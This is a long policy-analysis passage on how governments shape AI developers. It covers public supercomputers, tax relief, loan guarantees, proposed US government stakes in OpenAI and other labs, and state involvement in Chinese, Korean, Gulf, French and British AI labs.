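The French company Mistral is the best example of a commercial developer that benefited from public compute. When it released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer in Italy, for their resources and help. The paper on that model lists 18 authors, three of whom had also worked on the publicly funded BLOOM project. Public projects therefore gave Mistral some trained staff as well as some machine time.

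But Mistral would probably have existed without Leonardo. Its founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, raised €105 million within weeks of starting the company, and also used a private cloud provider for their first model. Mistral has since become Europe's best-known AI developer, though it remains behind the leading American labs.

Silo AI, the Finnish company that developed Poro with the University of Turku, learned to train large models on LUMI, which uses AMD accelerators. AMD, an American chip maker, bought the company in 2024 for about $665 million. Public computing had helped to create a skilled developer, and the sale may have strengthened AMD against Nvidia, but Europe did not gain a new independent lab.

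An American developer has used LUMI too. The Allen Institute for AI trained one of its first open models partly on the Finnish machine.

### The dispute over public AI

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, the Vanderbilt paper, argues that the US government should own data and models as well as computing. It also proposes regulating private AI companies like public utilities, for example by separating chip makers from cloud companies and model developers. Its main security argument, for which it cites Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine, is that a private supplier might withhold an essential service because its leaders disagreed with government policy.

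In his notes on the paper, Lockwood asks when a major technology company has ever punished the US government in this way. He argues that a company that punished one president would damage its relations with many later ones. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the paper's concern look more realistic, but the Pentagon could turn to competing labs, and no public cluster had a comparable model to offer.

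The paper also argues that the government needs its own frontier models for safety research, and that public employees should be the first to encounter dangerous abilities. Lockwood says competing directly with the largest AI companies is impossible in practice, and the results so far support him. Apertus, the most ambitious model in the table above, was trained with about 1% of the compute used for frontier models. But much safety research does not need a new frontier model. Researchers can already run strong open-weight models on public clusters and examine their internal workings, and government institutes test closed models with the companies' permission. The paper is right that a company could withdraw that permission, but Congress could require access for far less than it would cost to build a rival model.

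The Vanderbilt paper makes a fair point that public experts would help agencies judge what contractors offer them. Lockwood's objections about pay and contractors' good record are also fair, but the government's supercomputers work well partly because the laboratories employ people who understand them. A government that only had experience signing cloud contracts could not have negotiated a deal like the one for Lux, or noticed if it was overpaying.

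The Vanderbilt paper describes an industry with too few companies, while Lockwood sees one of the fiercest technology races in history. Both descriptions fit, because a handful of very large companies are competing hard. The paper's proposal that infrastructure owners serve all customers on equal terms would also be useful for public machines. On Lux, AMD chooses some of the outside partners who get computing time, and it has little reason to help a company that competes with it. The Department of Energy could instead let independent reviewers allocate that time, or sell it to anyone at a published price.

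If the government mainly fears that a supplier will refuse a military task, it could keep an open-weight model on its own computers and adapt it for essential work, and may not need a new frontier lab. The strongest open-weight models are currently Chinese, so the armed forces might have to accept a weaker American one. But a computer the size of Lux could probably do much of the work, at a small fraction of the cost of a complete frontier developer.

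## Which labs gain from subsidies, guarantees and government shareholdings?

Subsidies for AI infrastructure mostly help the companies that own data centres, while many labs only rent them. Loan guarantees favour labs with large debts, and purchase contracts help small labs with few other customers the most. A government shareholding brings a lab new money only if the government pays the lab for the shares. Even without new money, a shareholding can help the lab if lenders and officials begin to treat the lab as partly the state's own.

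### Tax relief, land and power

A law passed in July 2025 lets American companies deduct the full price of new equipment, including AI chips, from their taxable profits in the year they start using it. Federal corporation tax is 21%, so a profitable hyperscaler that buys $1 billion of chips immediately saves $210 million. A lab that makes no taxable profit for five years must wait that long for the same saving, which at a discount rate of 8% is worth $143 million today. The lab's disadvantage is about 7% of the price of the chips.

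A lab that rents its chips can't claim the tax deduction for buying them, because the cloud company owns them. Cloud companies might pass on some of the saving by charging lower rents, but they have little reason to while computing is scarce.

Loss-making labs would gain more from a credit that the government pays in cash. The United States already offers one worth 35% of the cost of new chip factories, and in October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend it to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. At the typical price of $44 billion per gigawatt given by Epoch AI, a 35% credit would be worth about $15 billion for each gigawatt of servers. Amazon and Google would collect more of this money than any new lab because they build more.

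Government help with land and power also favours large projects. In July 2025 President Trump ordered faster permits for AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for private developers. The servers for a 100-megawatt project cost about $4.4 billion at Epoch AI's price. The developer still pays for the buildings and machines, so the main benefit is opening sooner. If a data centre earned the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX, opening six months early would bring forward $7.5 billion of rent, before running costs.

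### Purchase contracts

A government contract can help a company before any money arrives, because the company can show it to lenders as evidence of future income. In December 2008 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX $1.6 billion for 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station. SpaceX was then close to bankruptcy and had reached orbit only once. It has since become the world's largest launch company, and it now owns one of the five leading American labs.

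The Pentagon's AI contracts have been too small to have this effect on the leading labs. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Spread over two years, the full amount is $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualised sales in the third quarter of 2026. The same contract would raise a start-up's annual sales from $20 million to $120 million.

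The large labs can also afford to sell to the government at a loss. In August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered their AI products to the US government for $1 or less per agency. This was good for taxpayers, but a small developer that needs to earn money from each customer could not match it. If the government wanted its contracts to create competitors, it would have to pay realistic prices and reserve some work for newer companies.

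### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a conference that banks, private investors and perhaps the government could help finance the company's data centres. She said a federal backstop, a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot, would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI borrow a larger share of the price of its chips. Within hours she withdrew the word "backstop" and said the company was not seeking one.

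David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that at least five American companies were building frontier models, so others would replace one that failed. Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories. OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its sales were running at about $20 billion a year.

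A guarantee for a chip factory could help every lab that needs chips, much as TSMC made entry easier for chip designers. A guarantee for OpenAI's data centres would help OpenAI at its competitors' expense. A simple model shows how large that advantage could be. Suppose lenders can earn 4.5% on government bonds. A lab has a probability p of defaulting within a year, and lenders then recover 40% of their money unless the government repays them in full, which it does with probability q. Lenders break even at the interest rate i that solves this equation:

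[1 − p(1 − q)] × (1 + i) + p(1 − q) × 0.4 = 1.045

| Lab's yearly risk of default | No chance of rescue | 50% chance of rescue | Certain rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 7.9% | 4.5% |

A lab with $50 billion of debt and a 5% risk of default pays about $3.9 billion a year in interest if lenders expect no government rescue. If they see an even chance of a rescue, the lab saves about $0.9 billion a year, even though the government has promised and spent nothing. An equally risky competitor that lenders don't expect to be rescued pays the full rate.

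Expecting a rescue also encourages a lab to take risks. If the lab orders so much computing that its risk of default doubles to 10%, unprotected lenders charge it an extra $1.9 billion a year in interest. Lenders who are certain of a rescue still charge 4.5%, so the lab pays nothing extra for the added risk. Taxpayers bear much of the loss if the investment fails, while the lab's owners keep the profits if it succeeds.

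The government can charge a lab a fee for a formal guarantee. In the 5% case, a fee of about $1.6 billion a year would cover the government's expected losses and cancel most of the lab's saving. But the government cannot charge for a rescue that lenders only expect. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies that financed American mortgages, told investors that the government did not guarantee their debts. Investors assumed the government would rescue the companies anyway and lent to them at low interest rates for decades. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and it eventually put about $190 billion into them.

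Sacks's argument is convincing if one lab fails because its competitors have better models. It is weaker if several labs fail together, or if one lab's unpaid bills threaten the cloud companies that built data centres for it. Lenders therefore have most reason to expect a rescue of the labs with the largest commitments, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A small lab could close without endangering anyone else, so lenders would charge it an interest rate that assumes no rescue.

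### Intel, MP Materials and US Steel

By June 2026 the Trump administration held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate reported by Lichtenberg. The three best-known deals each give the government a different kind of influence, and none involves an AI lab.

| | Intel | MP Materials | US Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Chips | Rare-earth mining and magnets | Steel |
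| Date of deal | August 2025 | July 2025 | June 2025 |
| What the government gave | $8.9 billion in grants already awarded but not yet paid | $400 million for shares, a $150 million loan and a ten-year price guarantee | Approval of a takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel |
| Holding | 9.9% | About 15%, if the Pentagon uses all its rights to shares | One golden share |
| Source of influence | A large but mostly passive shareholding | The Pentagon's role as large shareholder and guaranteed buyer | Vetoes over plant closures and other decisions |

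The government had already agreed to provide the $8.9 billion, mostly as grants, before the deal gave it Intel shares in return. It took no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). That would turn $8.9 billion into more than $40 billion. But chip companies' shares had generally risen, so the profit does not show that government ownership improved Intel.

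MP Materials received much more protection from competition. If the market price of its main rare-earth product falls below $110 a kilogram, the Pentagon pays the difference. At a market price of $60, MP Materials earns $110, while an American mine without the guarantee earns $60. The Pentagon also promised that, for ten years, every magnet from the company's new factory would have a buyer. Apple agreed to a $500 million deal with MP Materials within a week of the Pentagon's investment, so the guarantee seems to have helped attract private customers. A similar promise to one AI lab, such as a minimum price for its services, would make it very hard for competitors to win the same investors.

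The golden share in US Steel cost the government nothing and pays no dividends. It lets the president stop the company from closing plants, moving production abroad or cutting promised investment. The government has already used its influence to keep a plant in Illinois open. A golden share in a lab could carry a veto over a merger, the transfer of model weights abroad or the release of a model. China already holds golden shares in some of its technology companies. Deutscher (2026) notes in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that it is unclear whether Washington wants similar rights over AI developers.

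### From Trump's remark to OpenAI's offer

Altman raised the idea of a government stake with Trump personally in early 2025, according to Quartz (2026). In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth of AI. On 5 June Trump said that under such a plan the public "essentially becomes a partner" in the companies. People in the industry had discussed stakes of 1–5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), far below the 50% that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted.

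In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* adds that Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same stake to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI would donate its shares, so the government would not have to pay for them (The Next Web, 2026).

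Trump's cabinet had not agreed who should hold the shares. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them for Trump Accounts, new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025) states that the accounts may by law hold only funds that track the broad US stock market. Congress would therefore have to change the rules before they could hold a block of OpenAI shares, but the accounts will own some shares in any lab that joins the indexes those funds follow.

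Other companies were less enthusiastic. Executives at Microsoft and Meta rejected the idea in June, Semafor reports. Reuters reports that the Trump administration and Anthropic had not discussed the government taking a stake in the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes letting accounts like the Trump Accounts hold stakes in AI companies. It reserves sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing for a future of unprecedented unemployment, and says it is less certain about the right policy for that scenario. Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the supporters of a fund but omits the unemployment condition.

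In July Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, gave shares worth $325 million to the Trump Accounts without waiting for a government plan (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Trump cheers Gwynne Shotwell*). Divided among all American children, the gift comes to less than $5 each.

Neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement by early December 2026. The government was able to take shares in Intel because an existing law had provided the grants, but a deal with the labs would probably need a new act of Congress. Roll Call (2026) notes that Sanders's bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of June 2026. Democrats will lead Congress from January 2027, according to Ortutay. That should help Sanders, but he would still have to reintroduce the bill, win over enough senators and overcome a possible veto from a president who prefers voluntary stakes.

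### What would a 5% stake be worth?

If the government owned 5% of a lab worth $1 trillion, its shares would be worth $50 billion, or about $145 for each US resident. A fund that held those shares and paid out 5% of its value every year would give each resident about $7 a year. Equal stakes in five such labs would raise the yearly payment to about $36, which is too little to replace anyone's wages.

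A 5% stake would also give the government very little control. Anthropic's founders hold just over half the votes through their special share, so 5% of the ordinary shares would carry about 2.5% of the votes. A non-profit foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI but has almost complete control over who sits on the board, through a special class of stock described by Fortune (2026). Microsoft owns about 27%, according to Forkast, but cannot choose the board. The government would need a golden share or a similar agreement to have much influence over either lab.

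### Bought, donated and taxed shares

The effect of a stake on competition depends on how the government gets it. The table shows the immediate effects for a lab worth $1 trillion, assuming the government pays a fair price for any shares it buys and that nothing else changes the company's value.

| How the government gets the shares | Government pays | Lab receives | Existing owners lose |
|---|---|---|---|
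| Buys new shares equal to 5% | $52.6 billion | $52.6 billion | Nothing |
| Buys 5% from other shareholders | $50 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Accepts a gift of new shares equal to 5% | Nothing | Nothing | $50 billion |
| Takes 50% in new shares as a tax | Nothing | Nothing | $500 billion |

A government helps a lab most directly by buying new shares. The $52.6 billion is slightly more than OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, so a government that invested this much in one lab could pay for a year of its computing, while competitors would have to raise money from private investors. The price is higher than the value of the stake in the earlier example because the new money makes the company worth more.

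A lab that gives shares to the government receives no cash, so its owners must expect some other benefit, possibly lower borrowing costs. The Decoder notes that a bailout of OpenAI becomes more likely once the government owns part of it. But even if the stake raised the expected chance of rescue from zero to 50%, the saving in the earlier example would be only $0.9 billion a year. The shares OpenAI proposed to give were worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

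Political protection could be worth more. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* interprets OpenAI's offer as a hedge against Sanders's plan. A 50% tax would cost OpenAI's owners $426 billion, so the gift would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that tax by ten percentage points. But Altman had proposed a government stake more than a year before Sanders published his bill, so hedging may not have been OpenAI's motive.

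A tax collected in shares would not depend on companies volunteering. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers AI businesses with yearly receipts above $200 million, including owners of large data centres and makers of AI chips as well as the labs. Each company would issue new shares until the government held half of every class. This might weaken the protection Anthropic's founders get from their special share, because the company would apparently have to create a matching one for the government. A court could then have to decide what happens when two shares each carry a majority of the votes.

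The tax would also apply whenever a company issued more shares, although Sanders describes it as a one-time measure. For every share the company sold to an investor or gave to an employee, it would have to give another to the fund. If it raised $10 billion from investors after the tax, its private owners would transfer about $5 billion of value to the fund. This would make it harder for growing labs to catch up with the leaders, because they would have to raise money from investors repeatedly, while a lab that could pay for research from its profits would rarely need to.

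The tax bill would also make large companies separate their AI businesses from everything else within 90 days and forbid the two sides from financing each other. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab would lose the advertising profits that support them, though they could probably keep their AI data centres, which count as AI businesses. The separation would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic less because they have no parent company.

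### One government in three roles

A government that owns part of a lab may also regulate it and buy its products. Axios reported that, at the time of OpenAI's offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. If the government owned 5% of a $1 trillion lab and a release would raise the lab's value by 10%, approving it would add $5 billion to the public's holding. Officials would not receive the money, but a president who had promised voters a share of AI profits would have a reason to want the release.

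The conflict is worse if the government owns shares in only some labs. If it had owned part of OpenAI in June 2026, its export restriction on Anthropic could have sent customers to a company it partly owned. Even if officials had acted purely for security reasons, Anthropic would have had good grounds to suspect favouritism, and other labs would have concluded that giving the government shares was a sensible precaution.

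The same conflict affects purchasing. An agency might choose a lab the government has invested in because its model is the best, but a competitor that lost the contract could not be sure that was the reason. Universal Asset Owners asks whether procurement officers would face accusations of favouritism. It also points out that a stake could make regulators stricter, because public ownership raises the standard of accountability. Favouritism and stricter regulation could both happen at different times, as presidents and priorities change.

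Ownership would also give officials another way to press a lab on how the armed forces may use its models. A small passive holding would add little leverage, since the government can already cancel contracts, but a golden share could add a great deal if it let the president veto a new chief executive or the sale of a business until the lab changed its policy.

Congress could reduce these conflicts by giving the shares to an independent body. Sanders's bill proposes a seven-member commission with no more than four members from one party. Members would serve five-year terms and own no shares in AI companies. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, and the president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The limit on removal may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly allowed Trump to dismiss members of commissions with similar safeguards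 while they challenged their dismissals in court.

An independent, non-voting fund would have less opportunity to interfere, but the government would still gain financially when the labs in the fund did well. A fund that tracked the whole stock market would create a much smaller conflict of interest, because if one lab took customers from another, the fund's gain on the first would largely offset its loss on the second. It would also own new competitors once they listed, without officials having to choose them.

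### Would stakes in every lab keep newcomers out?

Under Altman's plan for equal contributions, the government would have no financial reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, but it would still have a reason to prefer all of them to a company outside the fund. Suppose the fund owns 5% of each of five labs worth $1 trillion, a holding of $250 billion. If a newcomer with a cheaper model takes a tenth of the labs' value, the fund loses $25 billion. The public may gain more than that from lower prices, but the fund's accounts would show only the loss.

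Officials could protect the fund without openly banning anybody, by writing security rules that only large labs could afford, giving those labs early access to federal sites, or failing to challenge a merger. The labs would lobby for such measures even without a fund, but the fund would let them argue that a threat to their profits was a threat to every citizen's dividend. Ethan Zuckerman similarly warns in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

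Government endorsement could also affect investors and customers directly. David Sherman of io.net, a company that sells decentralised cloud computing, told Axios that a federal stake in OpenAI would give the company a government stamp of approval while other developers struggled to get chips. Sherman's company has an interest in the matter, but a start-up without a federal shareholder would be at a disadvantage if lenders thought only its competitors would be rescued.

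Requiring newcomers to join the fund would reduce the government's bias against them but make entry more expensive. A 5% contribution is modest for an established lab, but it adds another claim on a start-up that has already sold much of itself to investors and may never make a profit. A threshold based on market value would let newcomers grow before they had to contribute. The $200 million threshold in Sanders's bill would apply much earlier, at about 0.3% of Anthropic's current annualised sales.

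The bill would require the commission to manage its shares to promote fair competition, and would bar it from using its votes to coordinate competing companies. These rules would make it harder for the commission to arrange higher prices or divide customers among the labs. They would not stop Congress or the White House from favouring established labs through other policies, so rules requiring equal treatment of newcomers in permits, contracts and access to public computers would matter as much as the fund's own rules.

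### The case for public shares

Sanders argues for public shareholdings mainly because the public contributed to AI, but there is also a practical argument for them. Much of a lab's value lies in profits it has not yet made. A tax on profits collects little from a company that spends nearly everything on growth, whereas shares give the public part of the company's expected value at once. The government would also pay nothing for shares that were donated or collected as a tax, although they would still lose value if the market fell.

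A public stake could also help insure people against losing work to AI. If AI replaces many workers, wages and the taxes on them may fall while the value of AI companies rises, so a public fund that owns shares in those companies would be worth more when people most needed the money. If AI proves disappointing, the fund will be worth less, but fewer people will have lost their jobs to it. A broad fund would provide better insurance than shares in one lab, because nobody knows which company will profit from automation.

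Getting cash out of the shares is harder. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone more than $1,000. That would take $350 billion a year. If the companies paid it in dividends, they would owe the same amount to the private owners of the other half, and the $700 billion total would be almost as much as the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time. The fund could sell some shares instead, but large sales would lower the share price and gradually reduce the public's votes.

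Norway's fund avoids much of this problem because it began with oil revenue that the government had already received. Zuckerman notes that it manages more than $2 trillion, spread across thousands of companies worldwide. Norway uses the fund to depend less on one industry, whereas a fund holding only AI shares would make American households more dependent on one. They might then demand that the government rescue the industry after a crash. Sanders's bill bars the fund from paying for a rescue, but Congress could still use other money.

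The public could share the gains without owning any labs. Axios lists proposals for a levy on companies' pre-tax income and a tax on tokens. The token tax would raise money even from unprofitable labs, though customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices. According to The Next Web, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is considering share grants for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and a fund financed by taxes on AI productivity gains.

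Votes are harder to replace than money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says the public should use its shares and board seats to help determine the future of AI. Public directors could see plans that a lab never discloses to regulators, and they could object before it trains a model instead of waiting for its release. His bill would prevent shareholders from suing them for putting worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. Half the votes would give the public much more influence than 5% would. But they would also give a future government a powerful way to direct every large lab at once, and the public would have to trust the commission to resist that government.

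## How do China and other states shape who builds AI?

China steers its leading AI labs through investment, permits and pressure but leaves them in private hands. Several of them are within about half a year of the frontier. South Korea, the Gulf states, France and Britain also fund their own developers, which rely on American chips and are much further behind.

### State money in Chinese labs

In January 2025 China's industry and finance ministries set up a national AI fund of 60.06 billion yuan (about $9 billion). The fund doesn't publish a list of its investments, but Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) lists about 16, compiled from company registers and press reports. The fund paid roughly 980 million yuan for 0.28% of DeepSeek and led a funding round of more than $3.5 billion for Moonshot. It also put 1.4 billion yuan into Kling AI, the video-model business of the app company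 Kuaishou, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). After 21 months, its traceable spending was about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund.

State-owned companies can invest more than China's national AI fund. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's latest round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the contribution of China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, at about 7.7% of the money. The round's investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, so China Mobile has about 1.3% of the company. At DeepSeek's new value of 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion), that stake cost roughly 8 billion yuan, eight times what the national AI fund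 paid for its own.

These holdings bring little formal control. Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL, all private investors, each put in more than China Mobile. In an earlier round, DeepSeek made investors place their money in a partnership run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026).

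The state has more influence over new companies. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. The figure covers all industries, but it suggests that a new lab without a rich parent company would struggle to avoid state money. That money can come from several cities. In March 2025 the lab Zhipu, now called Z.ai, raised 500 million yuan from a state company in Zhuhai, 300 million from Chengdu, and more than 1 billion from investors including a Hangzhou city fund. Rivalry between cities may be one reason China has several labs instead of a single national champion.

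### Golden shares and registration

The Chinese state holds a golden share in ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao chatbot. In 2021 a company part-owned by the China Internet Investment Fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary for about 2 million yuan and received one of its three board seats. China's internet regulator and finance ministry founded the fund, which has since invested in at least 36 AI companies, by Sina's count. None of the state investments in DeepSeek or Moonshot is publicly known to carry a similar board seat.

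The same regulator decides which chatbots the Chinese public may use. Since August 2023 developers have had to pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so the rule has not kept the market small. The rule lets officials demand changes before launch, including to answers on political subjects, and gives them a reason to investigate afterwards. In September 2026 the regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

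### Cheap computing and Chinese chips

Chinese cities subsidise computing through vouchers. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan, about $84 million. At $2 an hour per chip, that would pay to rent nearly 5,000 H100s for a year, which is useful to a start-up but far too little for a frontier lab.

Chinese officials also press companies to buy domestic AI chips. In September 2025 the internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. Two months later Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and to remove foreign chips from projects less than 30% complete. Some provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use domestic chips.

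This policy gives Huawei and other Chinese chip makers guaranteed customers, but it can slow the labs. After releasing R1, DeepSeek tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, as the authorities had encouraged it to do. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that technical failures had forced it to return to Nvidia chips for training and delayed the model. Z.ai had more success in January 2026 with an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips, though this is a smaller task than training a frontier language model. The leading labs still appear to want Nvidia's hardware. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

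### Limits on travel and foreign sales

Since early 2026 China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, InternetUA reports, citing Bloomberg. By late September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to leave, even for short trips. Rules that took effect on 15 September let officials impose exit bans on citizens who endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Pandey, in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans Over National & Tech Security Concerns*, adds that the bans can apply to people who break technology export rules.

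China has also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. The order prevented an American lab from absorbing a Chinese developer, but it also gave investors in other start-ups reason to think they may not be able to sell to the richest buyers.

Together, these measures address a problem that American officials would face after a takeover, when they could not stop researchers from resigning to join a competitor. A Chinese engineer can still change jobs within China but may find it hard to join a lab in California. However, Bloomberg's report suggests that the measures may eventually lead ambitious specialists to leave China early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop.

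### Would seizing a lab weaken China?

The Cairo Review argues that a state takeover of Chinese AI labs could drive out their best staff and make managers answer to officials instead of customers. The labs need elite engineers, paying customers, contact with foreign researchers and enough freedom to try new methods. China also has less to gain from ownership than the United States, because it can already influence labs through permits, state purchasing and access to computing.

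According to the article, Beijing would probably consider harsher measures if a lab became indispensable and refused official guidance, or if a model caused a serious security or political incident. A war over Taiwan, a dangerous American breakthrough, or labs' use of foreign computing that Beijing could not control could also lead to such measures. Even then, China would probably start with tighter licences, compulsory government access and partnerships with state companies.

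The number and quality of Chinese labs fit this argument. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all develop large general-purpose models, and the lead changes often. DeepSeek had the most celebrated Chinese model in January 2025, and Moonshot did in July 2026. Investors have not settled on a winner either. In June 2026 Z.ai was worth about $80 billion, while DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of $59 billion and Moonshot $30 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*. By November DeepSeek's valuation had exceeded Z.ai's June figure.

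This supports the view that heavy state direction can coexist with competition. China has not seized a leading lab, so we can't tell from this what a seizure would do. State-owned developers offer a rough comparison. China Telecom has plenty of computing power and has trained large models on Chinese chips since 2024, but the Chinese models that stood out in the American and British government tests all came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. However, China Telecom is mainly a telephone company, so its weaker position may have little to do with state ownership.

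Public research also helped the private labs get started. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, led the WuDao language-model project at the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, also worked on it. The state paid for early work and the people who did it later built competing companies, as happened with America's wartime research contracts.

The Cairo Review warns that China's new controls could together gradually make its labs slower and less attractive to work for, even if each one is tolerable alone. Most of the travel rules are less than a year old, so their effect on research is not yet visible. Any slowdown would also be hard to attribute to Beijing's controls while American chip controls are tightening.

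### South Korea's contest

In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models: Naver, SK Telecom, LG, the AI business of the game company NC, and the start-up Upstage. It offered about 530 billion won ($380 million) worth of computing, data and help with hiring, and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained in 2027. The target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

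Regular elimination limits the money spent on weak projects, but the first round, in January 2026, showed how hard it is to define "national". The ministry removed Naver, one of the country's most experienced developers, because its model contained a component from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. It also eliminated NC for its lower score. In February it added another start-up, Motif Technologies.

The contest has mainly strengthened companies that already existed. Upstage's first-round model, Solar Open, uses 12 billion of its 102 billion weights for each token and was trained on nearly 20 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.3% of the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time. The programme's whole budget would cover about 5% of one year's spending by the cheaper of the two complete frontier developers costed earlier.

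South Korea has its own cloud companies, and SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the world's AI memory, but the teams in the country's contest train mostly on Nvidia accelerators. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 accelerators to the Korean government and companies. If one developer got a large share of these, the deal could matter more than the contest.

### Gulf money and American chips

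The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. One of its new developers is the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, which released Falcon 180B in September 2023. By the usual formula, training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4. No other state-run developer described here has come as close to the frontier, but the institute did not keep up. Its largest Falcon-H1 model, from 2025, has only 34 billion weights.

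The Emirati model Falcon 180B was trained on Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, and another Emirati model, K2 Think, is adapted from Alibaba's Qwen. The UAE has since accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for an agreement with Washington on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, is following a similar plan, which includes more than $100 billion of investment and a target of 2,200 megawatts. It has developed Arabic models, but none near the frontier. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, so the United States still controls how fast both can grow.

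Much Gulf money also goes to American labs. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Humain announced a $3 billion investment in xAI in February 2026. Gulf states may do more to keep several frontier labs in business through these investments than by building their own models.

### France and Britain

France has backed an existing AI developer, Mistral, instead of creating a new one. The state owns a small part of the company through Bpifrance, its public investment bank. The biggest investor in Mistral's September 2025 round was ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, which paid €1.3 billion. France also supports Mistral as a customer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure.

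Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. If the chips ran for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they performed about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 2% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Mistral is building its own data centres, which reduces its dependence on American cloud companies but not on Nvidia.

Britain has strong researchers but no independent frontier lab. DeepMind was an independent London company until Google bought it in 2014. A golden share with a veto over foreign takeovers, like the one Britain kept in Rolls-Royce, could have stopped the sale. But DeepMind might then have lacked the money and computing power to stay at the frontier, so it would also have needed a large investment.

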